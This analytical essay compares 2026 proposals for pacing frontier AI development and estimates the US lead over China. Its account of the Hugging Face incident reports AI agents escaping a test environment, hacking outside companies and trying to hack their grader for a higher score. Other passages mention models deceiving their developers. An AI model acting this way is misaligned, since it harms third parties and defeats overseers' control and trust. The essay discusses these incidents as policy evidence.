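In "Against SURA" (autumn 2026), Scott Alexander, who runs Astral Codex Ten and helped write *AI 2027*, proposed a plan that does not depend on governments. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", his name for the view that safety-minded companies and countries should stop building advanced AI even if their rivals continue, and that worried employees should quit (definition in Mowshowitz 2026, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*).

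In a later reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves. But he thinks a global pause probably will not happen, and in that case he wants careful companies to be in a good position. They would build very powerful AI as far ahead of their careless rivals as they could, work on making it safe, and release it "at the last possible moment" before those rivals overtook them.

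A company can spend longer on safety if its closest competitors pause with it. Suppose company A is one month ahead of company B and five months ahead of company C, and that A and B care about safety but C does not. Anthropic's delay clause counts every competitor, so under it A has a lead of only one month. If A and B pause together, only their leads over C matter, so A can spend almost five months on safety and B almost four.

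The example also shows how much depends on the companies trusting each other. If A suspects that B will resume after two weeks, A is back to a lead of one month. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long pseudonymous critique, estimates that Anthropic would have less than one month of lead to use on its own, which is under a twelfth of what Marsh wants for Plan B.

Waiting until the last possible moment leaves no margin for error. A and B would have to know when C was going to finish, and companies keep such dates secret. If their estimate could be off by two months, A would have to release its system after three months to be sure of coming first. C's progress, not a safety standard, would also set the deadline, so A would release at the end of the five months whether or not the safety work had succeeded.

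Alexander's plan accepts this because the alternative is a system from a company that did no such work. This reasoning works only if releasing the safer system first prevents the more dangerous one from doing harm. In an invented example, A's system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and C's has a 50 percent chance. If A's release prevents C's system from doing harm, the risk falls from 50 to 20 percent. If C releases its system a month later anyway and the two risks are independent, the total risk is 60 percent, compared with 50 percent if A had built nothing.

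A's system might reduce the danger from C's, for example by strengthening defences against it. Otherwise A needs a way to stop C. CA23 thinks Anthropic's actual strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause to do alignment research, and then gamble on a "pivotal act", one decisive action that ends the danger from everyone else's AI, perhaps by disabling their projects. Armstrong and colleagues' model avoids the problem by assuming that the race ends when the first team finishes, but a company that finished a few weeks ahead would have to end the race itself.

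In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that Alexander's plan is effectively the same as openly seeking American dominance. In both cases, people who think they are the good guys speed up to reach powerful AI before the bad guys. Alexander answers that he wants a mutual pause first. This is a real difference, but the two groups would act differently only if the rivals offered to stop or the careful companies got far enough ahead to pause. Until then, both would be building AI as fast as they could.

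Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause is the best plan and may well fail, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But Alexander thinks unilateral stopping damages the fallback for when a pause fails, because it removes careful companies and careful employees from the race. Mowshowitz is unsure, but expects reasonable versions of unilateral stopping to help even the fallback on balance. He also thinks resignations draw public attention to the danger.

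Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a trial pause in which a leading company announces a halt to its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody else pauses. A two-month trial would shorten the company's lead by at most about two months. The company could define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors.

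Irving doubts that a company would more readily promise to pause on the condition that others did too, because it would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. His own proposal requires a similar judgement at the end, when the company decides whether the others have paused. But even if it cannot tell, it will already have spent two months on safety, whereas a company waiting for proof would never have started.

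### The six questions applied to the plans

The table leaves out *AI 2040*'s main plan, which relies on an agreement instead of a lead.

| Question | Marsh's Plan B | *AI 2027*, slowdown branch | Alexander's fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of the lead | US lead in AI capabilities | Months between OpenBrain and DeepCent | Distance to the nearest company that will not pause |
| Size | At least one year | Two months | As large as possible, with no minimum |
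| Amount to spend | The lead, with no reserve mentioned | Most of it | Almost all of it |
| What starts the slowdown | Reaching the most capable AI that people can control | Signs that a model is deceiving its developers | Having built very powerful and dangerous AI |
| What ends it | Not stated | New systems that researchers can understand and trust | A careless rival about to overtake |
| Who decides | The US government | A committee of company leaders and officials | The companies |

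The numbers differ in kind as well as size. Marsh's one year is a target, and he does not derive it from an estimate of how long alignment research would take. CA23's figure of less than a month estimates the lead one company would have, not the lead it would need. The six and two months in *AI 2027* are fiction, though based on forecasts, and the ten-year delay in *AI 2040* is a recommendation in the form of a story. The scenario writers have a good forecasting record. Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in a 2025 AI forecasting contest, according to Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. But someone can be good at predicting when AI will reach a given level without knowing how many months it takes to make that AI safe.

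These plans are more specific about what should start a slowdown than the earlier proposals are. All three wait until a dangerous system exists or nearly exists, which makes the trigger hard to use. Marsh gives no test for whether people can still control a system, and a model that was deceiving its developers would try to pass any test they devised. In *AI 2027* the committee has to choose while the evidence is still inconclusive. It slows down in one branch but continues on the same evidence in the other, which ends in extinction.

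## The 2026 pacing proposals and Anthropic's delay of its next model

Between July and November 2026, several people who had wanted a large American lead began to call for slower AI development. They cited the speed of recent progress and an incident in which AI systems hacked other companies. The lead was still well short of the two years Dario Amodei had asked for in 2025.

### The Hugging Face incident and the July letter

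In mid-July Anthropic was still asking for a longer lead. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the company wanted tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked testing environment. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and broke in to get a higher score. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training its models. He later said on a podcast that AI development might have to slow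 down to give society time to protect itself.

A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Fist and Khan, *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

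OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said in its endorsement that AI progress might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it. It didn't specify how fast would be too fast, but a condition based on speed could be met whether the United States was far ahead of China or level with it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supported preparing early, because companies and governments that wait until they need to coordinate may find that they can't. In January, he had criticised Amodei for not discussing such preparation.

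### Amodei's two reasons

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wrote that the previous few months had convinced him that companies had to improve their models more slowly as well as spend more on safety.

His first reason was recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He feared that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. Later evidence supports his claim about speed. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before.

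The second reason was the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. Amodei described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, he wanted every frontier company to act as if this one had happened to it.

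Each reason makes the other more serious. Rapid progress leaves OpenAI less time to repair its test environment and study what went wrong before anyone builds a much stronger swarm, and that pace would be less alarming if the agents had behaved well.

### An extra year or two

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have. He does not want companies to stop training models, and he expects progress to still seem fast. He thinks the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gained an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and researchers used that time for alignment.

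He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments because some of these agreements would be legally difficult. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The same day, Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

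Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing could provide this time without sacrificing the American lead. That is hard to achieve if only the democracies slow down. In November he put the lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to *AI*, a newsletter post about the second essay (Parekh, 2026). Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and would reach the critical level in month 12, and China in month 21. If the United States takes an extra year, it arrives three months after China. If it takes two extra years, it arrives fifteen months after China.

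The plan therefore needs to delay China as well. An agreement could do that, or export controls that hold Chinese companies back more than they do now. The American advantage in chips might make up part of the difference.

### What Amodei proposed in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation based on the plan. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and let in outside evaluators. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release.

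Two further rules would slow development directly. The first would make a company wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one; Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days. The second would have the government block the training or deployment of models that had passed a set level of capability without a matching improvement in safety and security.

Amodei had also considered capping the computing power companies may use for capability research. He now prefers the second rule because it rewards safety work, Johnson reports. A company that makes its model safe can carry on sooner, whereas a cap on computing power would slow careful and careless companies equally. Amodei suggested that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was needed. In a second post, Parekh compares the resulting powers to a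 licence to train, because an agency could stop a training run even if no harm was imminent.

### What Anthropic did on its own

Anthropic also announced that it was postponing pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the models' alignment and protect their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Separately, it had stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, and had restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

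Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period, between a sixth and a quarter of the length Amodei wants the law to require. During that time it will not use a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, though its safety and security teams may use the model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said the period might be extended. He described the voluntary measures as experiments, so Anthropic could also drop them.

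Staffing changes may matter more than the fixed delays. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from its capability teams to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Even after a six-week delay ends, a research team that has lost some of its best people stays slower until the company replaces them or AI can do their work.

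### How much time the waits would gain

A waiting period delays progress by less than its length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research 10 percent faster, working without it for 60 days delays progress by between five and six days. If it would double the speed of research, the delay is 30 days. The rule therefore slows progress more as AI contributes more to AI research. That fits Amodei's comparison of the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps a chain reaction from running away.

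Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the total effect of waiting periods. In their forecasts, 60-day waits delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and 14-day waits delayed it by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new AI model. A 126-day delay is only about a third of the shortest extra time that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

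These estimates cover only the waiting period. The power to block unsafe models has no fixed length, so it could provide a year or two if developers needed that long to meet the standard, or no time if the standard were easy to meet. Whether the law would deliver what Amodei hopes for depends much more on that standard, which nobody has written yet, than on whether the waiting period is 60 or 90 days.

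### Whose lead the delay uses up

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would give up almost half its lead.

Anthropic's delay may not shrink the American lead over China at all. If OpenAI or Google continues at full speed and takes first place, the best American model will be about as far ahead as before. Constantin notes that a day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. By acting alone, Anthropic is mostly giving up its own lead over other American companies.

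A law would reduce the United States' lead over China because it would bind every American company. If 60-day waits delayed each company by 126 days and China kept its pace, the lead would shrink by about four months, which is a third of a twelve-month lead and just over two-thirds of a six-month one. In Amodei's 2025 example, the United States would have given up only a quarter of its lead.

### What the November essay says about China

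In the second essay, Amodei still calls a full pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's answer to people who fear that slowing down would let China win. Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back, must weigh the danger from China against the need for safety, and has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He also asks Congress to pass three bills, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

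Amodei thus treats the present lead as large enough for some caution. This is a marked change from 2025, when he wanted a two-year lead and gave six months as an example of how much of it the leader could spend. But "reasonable precautions" could mean a two-week wait or a much longer halt, and a lead big enough for a two-week wait may be far too small for the longer halt.

Amodei's requests to hold China back also complicate the third step of his plan. In the September essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry objected, and the headline of Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, summarises its complaint. Some cooperation has still proved possible. In a footnote to the November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up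 a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline requires much less trust than an agreement to slow down, since neither side gives up any capability.

### OpenAI's limits on capability

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after proving their safeguards are good enough. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. Parekh notes that their essay specifies no waiting period or enforcer. Amodei, by contrast, wants Congress to create an agency that can stop a training run.

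A limit of this kind would apply to an American company at the same level of capability whether its nearest Chinese rival was one month or three years behind. That makes it easier to test than a rule that depends on a rival's secret progress, if people can agree on how to measure capability.

OpenAI suggests perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of eight means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. Companies can calculate this single number for very different models.

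Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it can miss dangerous abilities. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, can make the model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while building a far more dangerous system. Until companies agree on a better measure, OpenAI's proposal has no definite point at which anyone must stop.

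### Objections to the pacing plans

Dave Karpf, a long-standing critic of technology executives' manifestos, objected to leaving the decision with the industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. In a summary of the argument, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Karpf also rejected the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because bank supervisors are effective only when the government can impose serious penalties.

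The November essay partly answers Karpf, since Amodei now wants the government to be able to block training. But that power is still only a proposal, and Anthropic went ahead with its share sale that month before announcing the delay. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading proves little, but it gives no sign that investors punished the company for waiting. If investors don't mind a six-week delay, Anthropic has less excuse for keeping its delays short.

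Mowshowitz agrees with much of the proposed law but rejects the reasoning behind it. He thinks Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk very small. He also criticises the "Race to the Top", Amodei's name for getting competitors to copy a leader's safety practices, because Anthropic has to race toward superintelligence to lead, and its competitors then race too. He considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think getting competitors to copy them is worth the added racing. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can still influence the others from second place.

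Elliot Leavy, who called Amodei's plan "a gift to China", objected to its effect on open models as well as to the risk of losing the race to superintelligence. As Leavy reads it, the plan requires an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong, which is impossible once people have downloaded an open model. He fears that the United States would stop producing open models while much of the developing world came to rely on Chinese ones.

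This would be a drawback if American companies wanted to release their best models openly. But Amodei would regulate only companies at or near the frontier, and the leading Chinese open models were several months behind it in mid-2026. An American developer could probably compete with those models without falling under the law. Leavy's complaint is also about who supplies the world's software, and a longer lead in private models would do little to change that.

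Stefan Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but sees a contradiction in the September essay. Amodei warns both that AI could escape human control and that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other national strength. Amodei could answer that pacing is meant to make control possible. The value of leading would then depend on the safety work succeeding, which is a reason to use more of the lead for that work.

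### What triggered the slowing

Both of Amodei's stated reasons for slowing down concern danger, and the Hugging Face incident is the kind of evidence he had said in April 2025 might make a slowdown possible. The size of the lead did not trigger his call. Anthropic was warning in July that China was catching up, and the lead of six to twelve months he described in November was at most half his earlier target. The lead still mattered to him, but as a reason to think the country could take the time to be careful.

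The trigger for the six-week delay is harder to identify. Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted it. Nolan reports that rumours had spread that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, but the company had not confirmed them and some experts doubted them. People worried about AI safety were also putting pressure on the company. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The pause in public releases is easier to explain, because Anthropic found that its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models.

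Anthropic's safety policy does not seem to have required the delay either. Amodei called the measures voluntary. The policy's delay clause applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor, which is unlikely when the leading American companies are a few months apart.

| Question | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's own measures | OpenAI's proposed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of the lead | None in the rules | None in the rules | None; AI is compared with people |
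| Size | Enough to afford precautions, with no number | Not stated | No lead required |
| Amount to spend | 60 to 90 days of waiting per model, or longer if an agency blocks one | 14 days of waiting per model, and at least six weeks before the next | Not stated |
| What starts the slowdown | A much more capable model, or one without matching safeguards | A new frontier model, or safeguards that Anthropic finds too weak | A model that reaches the agreed limit |
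| What ends it | The end of the wait, or adequate safeguards | The end of the wait, or progress that satisfies Anthropic | Proof of adequate safeguards |
| Who decides | A government agency | Anthropic | The companies, with no enforcer named |

None of the three specifies a reserve or how large a lead a country must have before it slows down. If China caught up, the proposed law would still require American companies to wait 60 to 90 days, unless Congress added an exception. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not get there first, which suggests he would want such an exception.

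The condition for resuming is vague in all three. Anthropic will extend the six-week delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but it has announced no test that the new model's security or alignment must pass. By the end of November it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were or how many remain. If pretraining starts in January, outsiders won't know whether the company met a safety standard or the six weeks had simply run out unless Anthropic publishes what satisfied it.

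## How large the American lead is in late 2026, and how much slowing it would allow

Several estimates from autumn 2026 put the best American AI models six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. In October, Jake Sullivan, who in 2022 had wanted as large a lead as possible in some technologies, told a Harvard audience that the lead in frontier AI was about six months. He also warned against staying ahead at the expense of safety, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November, the writer Dan Wang estimated the lead at six to nine months in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*. Even nine months is less than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for by 2028.

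### Turning test scores into months

The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into one score for each model. A Chinese model's lag can be measured as the time between the date an American model first exceeded its score and the date the Chinese model was released. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 162, on 23 October 2026. A commenter replying to Abu Baker noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded that score on 23 April, so the Chinese model was exactly six months behind at release.

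The lag grows until the next strong Chinese release. If no Chinese company released a stronger model in the following weeks, the best Chinese model on 5 December was still at a level American models had passed nearly seven and a half months earlier. Part of the difference between estimates of six months and nine may come from when people made the comparison.

Small differences in score can also change the estimated lag a lot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 163, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 164 instead of 162, the matching American model might have been released after June, and the lag would have been about four and a half months or less.

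SCSP puts the gap at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 points in November 2025. In mid-2026, Kimi K3 scored 158, five points below Fable 5. The best American score rose by about 21 points between January 2025 and June 2026, or a little over one point a month. At that rate, the gap was between two and three months in January 2025, about seven months in November 2025 and about four months in mid-2026. These conversions are rough because SCSP read the earlier scores off a chart, but they don't show a steadily growing lead.

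A lead of a few months can mean a large difference in what the models can do. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates that the length of software task a model can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, a model eight months ahead can handle tasks four times as long.

### Why the estimates differ

Some comparisons show almost no American lead. A Stanford University study concluded that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*). When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, its benchmark results seemed to put it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released seven days earlier, and Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports these results but rejects the conclusion that China had caught up, because the answer depends on what the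 benchmarks measure.

Governments have tested Chinese models as well. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the analyst Chris McGuire called Kimi K3 probably the most capable Chinese model and the best downloadable model in the world. In response to Moonshot's claim that K3 was comparable to the best American models, he cited a joint assessment by the US and British governments. Such assessments are useful because the examiners choose the tests, whereas a company announcing a model can choose the results that flatter it.

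A benchmark score can overstate how well a model does on new work, because training data is now so large that it often includes some version of the test questions. *The best Chinese LLMs offer* suggests that Chinese models may do worse than American ones on unfamiliar tasks, citing Yi, a model from the Chinese company 01, which did worse on fresh data. If this is generally true, the American lead is longer in practical work than on benchmarks. But American models are also trained on most of the internet, and Yi's result is weak evidence about Moonshot's best model.

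Most comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public while it improves its safeguards, so a comparison of public models may understate its lead. Chinese companies could be holding models back too. Unreleased models matter most for a slowdown because companies use them to develop the next generation.

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says only that Chinese models are behind by "several months or more", which is compatible with nearly all of these figures. Abu Baker argued that the gap was wider than one to three months, citing an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The gap may be growing. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export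 controls and a crackdown on distillation.

### Nine times as much computing power

Parrack, who analysed the question for Forethought in October 2026, accepts that the American lead in research is only a few months. He thinks the lead that matters is in computing power, where he estimates that the United States is ahead by several years and a factor of about nine. In his version of pacing, companies might cap the computing power they use for frontier research while continuing to sell AI services. They can then use the freed chips for other work, including safety research.

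Other estimates of the ratio are a little lower or higher. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 percent of the computing power and China 12 percent, a ratio of 6.4. Wang puts the ratio at roughly seven, and Astral Codex Ten puts it at ten. The ratio depends partly on which chips are counted as China's. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, lists smuggling and remote use of foreign hardware among the ways China gets around export controls. If these gave Chinese companies 50 percent more computing power, Parrack's ratio of nine to one would fall to six to one.

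According to Parrack, more computing power speeds up research by letting a company run more experiments at once and more copies of the AI systems that now do part of the research. Neither gives a proportional gain, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The leading American company in his analysis therefore does research only about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, despite having 3.5 times the computing power.

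If the same pattern holds at other scales, it gives the square-root rule used earlier, or more exactly:

speed ratio ≈ (computing power ratio)^0.51

An American company could then match its Chinese counterpart's pace with 29 percent of its computing power (1 divided by 3.5), leaving 71 percent for customers, safety and security. Parrack also suggests spending twice as much computing power on research as China does. That would take 57 percent of the leading company's chips and let it do research about 1.4 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, so its lead would grow even while it held back.

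But if American companies do research 1.9 times as fast, they should gain almost eleven months on their Chinese rivals every year, and Epoch's index shows no such gain. Parrack's conversion rate may be too high, or Chinese researchers may be making up the difference with better methods. The advantage may also have only begun to matter, since he expects computing power to count for more as AI does more of the research. Or Chinese companies may be keeping up by learning from American models, in which case their progress would slow when American progress did.

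### Three ways the chip advantage could fail

Parrack considers three objections, and the most serious is that China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs separate. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly argues that what matters is whether China can gather enough chips for one company to match American capabilities, regardless of the national totals. When the paper was written, CSIS thought China had enough chips for training runs on the scale of the leading American ones, which used about 100,000. It expected a single frontier model to need millions by 2030, which would be much harder for China to supply.

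Each of five American companies would have 1.8 times as many chips as a pooled Chinese project. By the formula above, each company could do research about 1.35 times as fast as the project, so it could slow to 74 percent of full speed without losing ground. With Wang's ratio of seven, it could slow only to 84 percent. Both figures assume that the two sides use the same share of their chips for research. A Chinese government project with no customers could use all of its chips for research, while an American company that needed half of its chips for customers would have slightly fewer left for research than the Chinese project.

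The nine-to-one ratio is therefore only a partial answer to this objection. The United States could pool its own chips, as the government does in *AI 2027*, or it could slow down less. Chinese companies would also have to give up most of their business if China pooled its chips. American officials would probably notice if Chinese AI services suddenly became scarce, and could then let American companies speed up again.

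Parrack also asks what would happen if export controls failed during a slowdown. If the leading Chinese company doubled its computing power, the American company's advantage would fall from 3.5 times to 1.75 times, which would still let it slow to about three-quarters of full speed. If the Chinese company quadrupled its computing power, the American company would have slightly less than its rival and no room to slow.

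Even if Washington allowed it, Chinese companies could not quickly buy as many chips as their American rivals, because their budgets are much smaller. Brookings reports that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in a single year. On average, each of the four would spend about nine times as much a year as Alibaba. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* found a similar difference among smaller companies. In one year, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The Chinese government could, however, give its companies more money.

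Electricity would be less of a problem for China. Wang notes that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against about 200 in the United States. He used to think China was better placed in the long run, because chips were its one great shortage. He has become less confident of this over the past year, partly because he expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. If he is right, the controls are more likely to fail because of smuggling or a change in American policy than because of Chinese manufacturing, and Washington has some influence over the first two.

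The remaining objection is that the United States might slow down too much and accidentally let China pull ahead. America's extra chips would probably let it recover from a small mistake. If it fell two months behind but still did research one and a half times as fast, it would catch up in four months. It might not recover from a larger mistake, so it matters how closely the United States watches China. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without China's cooperation, and that the United States extend its lead.

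### The gap if American companies slowed down

The estimates in months measure the gap at a time when American companies have hardly slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that pacing decisions should depend on how large the gap would be if those companies did slow down. In their account, China's own chips, researchers and data would keep producing progress whatever American companies did, but other sources of Chinese capability depend on the United States: distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, returning employees, purchased training environments and the use of American models as research assistants.

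Several of these would yield less if American progress slowed. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) argued that Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill, and weaker models and methods to steal. *America First* points out that some opponents of slowing down say both that China gets its progress by copying American models and that China would overtake the United States if American companies paused. These claims are in tension, because if copying were China's only source of progress, it could catch up but never overtake.

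The evidence on how much China relies on distillation is mixed. SCSP reports that Anthropic accused four Chinese companies of conducting at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release, which suggests that access to the latest model was valuable. But SCSP warns that the figures are Anthropic's allegations, and that benchmark scores cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of good Chinese engineering.

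*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that people have greatly exaggerated the effect of distillation. It accepts that text from frontier models gives a new model an efficient start in learning to reason, but denies that this is the main source of Chinese progress. Anthropic's own figures offer some support. Anthropic attributes more than 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba and about 3.4 million to Moonshot, yet McGuire thought Moonshot had the best Chinese model. The comparison is weak, because the figures cover different periods and Moonshot could also have used other American models.

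Even if distillation matters a great deal to Chinese progress, an American slowdown would not slow China immediately. A Chinese company that is eight months behind can keep learning from existing American models, and would run out of better models to copy only as it caught up. In that case, the American lead would shrink quickly at first, then more slowly.

American companies could speed up the effect by keeping their best models private or by blocking distillation more successfully. tilmanr and Schaeffer give distillation particular attention because it may contribute a lot and is comparatively easy to fix. Blocking it would slow China without an American slowdown. Chinese progress would also depend less on American progress, so a later American slowdown would slow China less. The United States would then have a longer lead, but each month of slowing would reduce it by more.

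### A stolen model

Theft could remove a lead much faster than distillation. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, while a spy who copies the weights of an unreleased model gets all of that model's capabilities. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, fears that China will steal the first AI system able to replace human researchers, leaving American companies without a lead they could use to work on safety. As evidence of weak security, Harjas describes how the start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. A government's hackers would have far more resources than a start-up.

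Harjas concludes that it makes no sense for American companies to push the frontier until they can keep such attackers out. Parrack likewise thinks slower development would allow more time for security. But delay also gives spies more time. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a successful theft is 5 percent a month and American companies are a year from the system they most need to protect. At full speed, the chance of a theft before they finish is 46 percent. If they take six months longer and change nothing else, it rises to 60 percent. If they instead use the first six months to improve security, and the monthly chance then falls to 1 percent, the total chance over the same 18 months is 35 percent. A slowdown therefore protects the lead only if companies use the time to improve security.

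If China stole an American AI system, it would not get the American chips. If the theft brought China level and American research then went 1.9 times as fast as China's, the United States would need about nine months to rebuild an eight-month lead. That may be too slow if the stolen system is already close to superintelligence.

### How much slowing the lead would allow

The formula given earlier for how long a slowdown can last assumed that the rival's pace stayed the same. Let L again be the lead in months and R the reserve. If the leader now makes s months of normal progress each month and the rival makes r, the slowdown can last

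T = (L − R) / (r − s)

months, as long as r is greater than s. As an illustration, take a lead of eight months and a reserve of two. If the rival continues at normal speed, the leader can stop completely for six months or work at half speed for twelve. If the American slowdown reduces the rival to three-quarters speed, the leader can work at half speed for 24 months.

In Amodei's 2025 example, the leader would use six months of a two-year lead, or a quarter of it, to slow down. A quarter of a six-to-nine-month lead is much less, about six to ten weeks. If every American company matched Anthropic's six-week delay, the slowdown would just fit within that limit.

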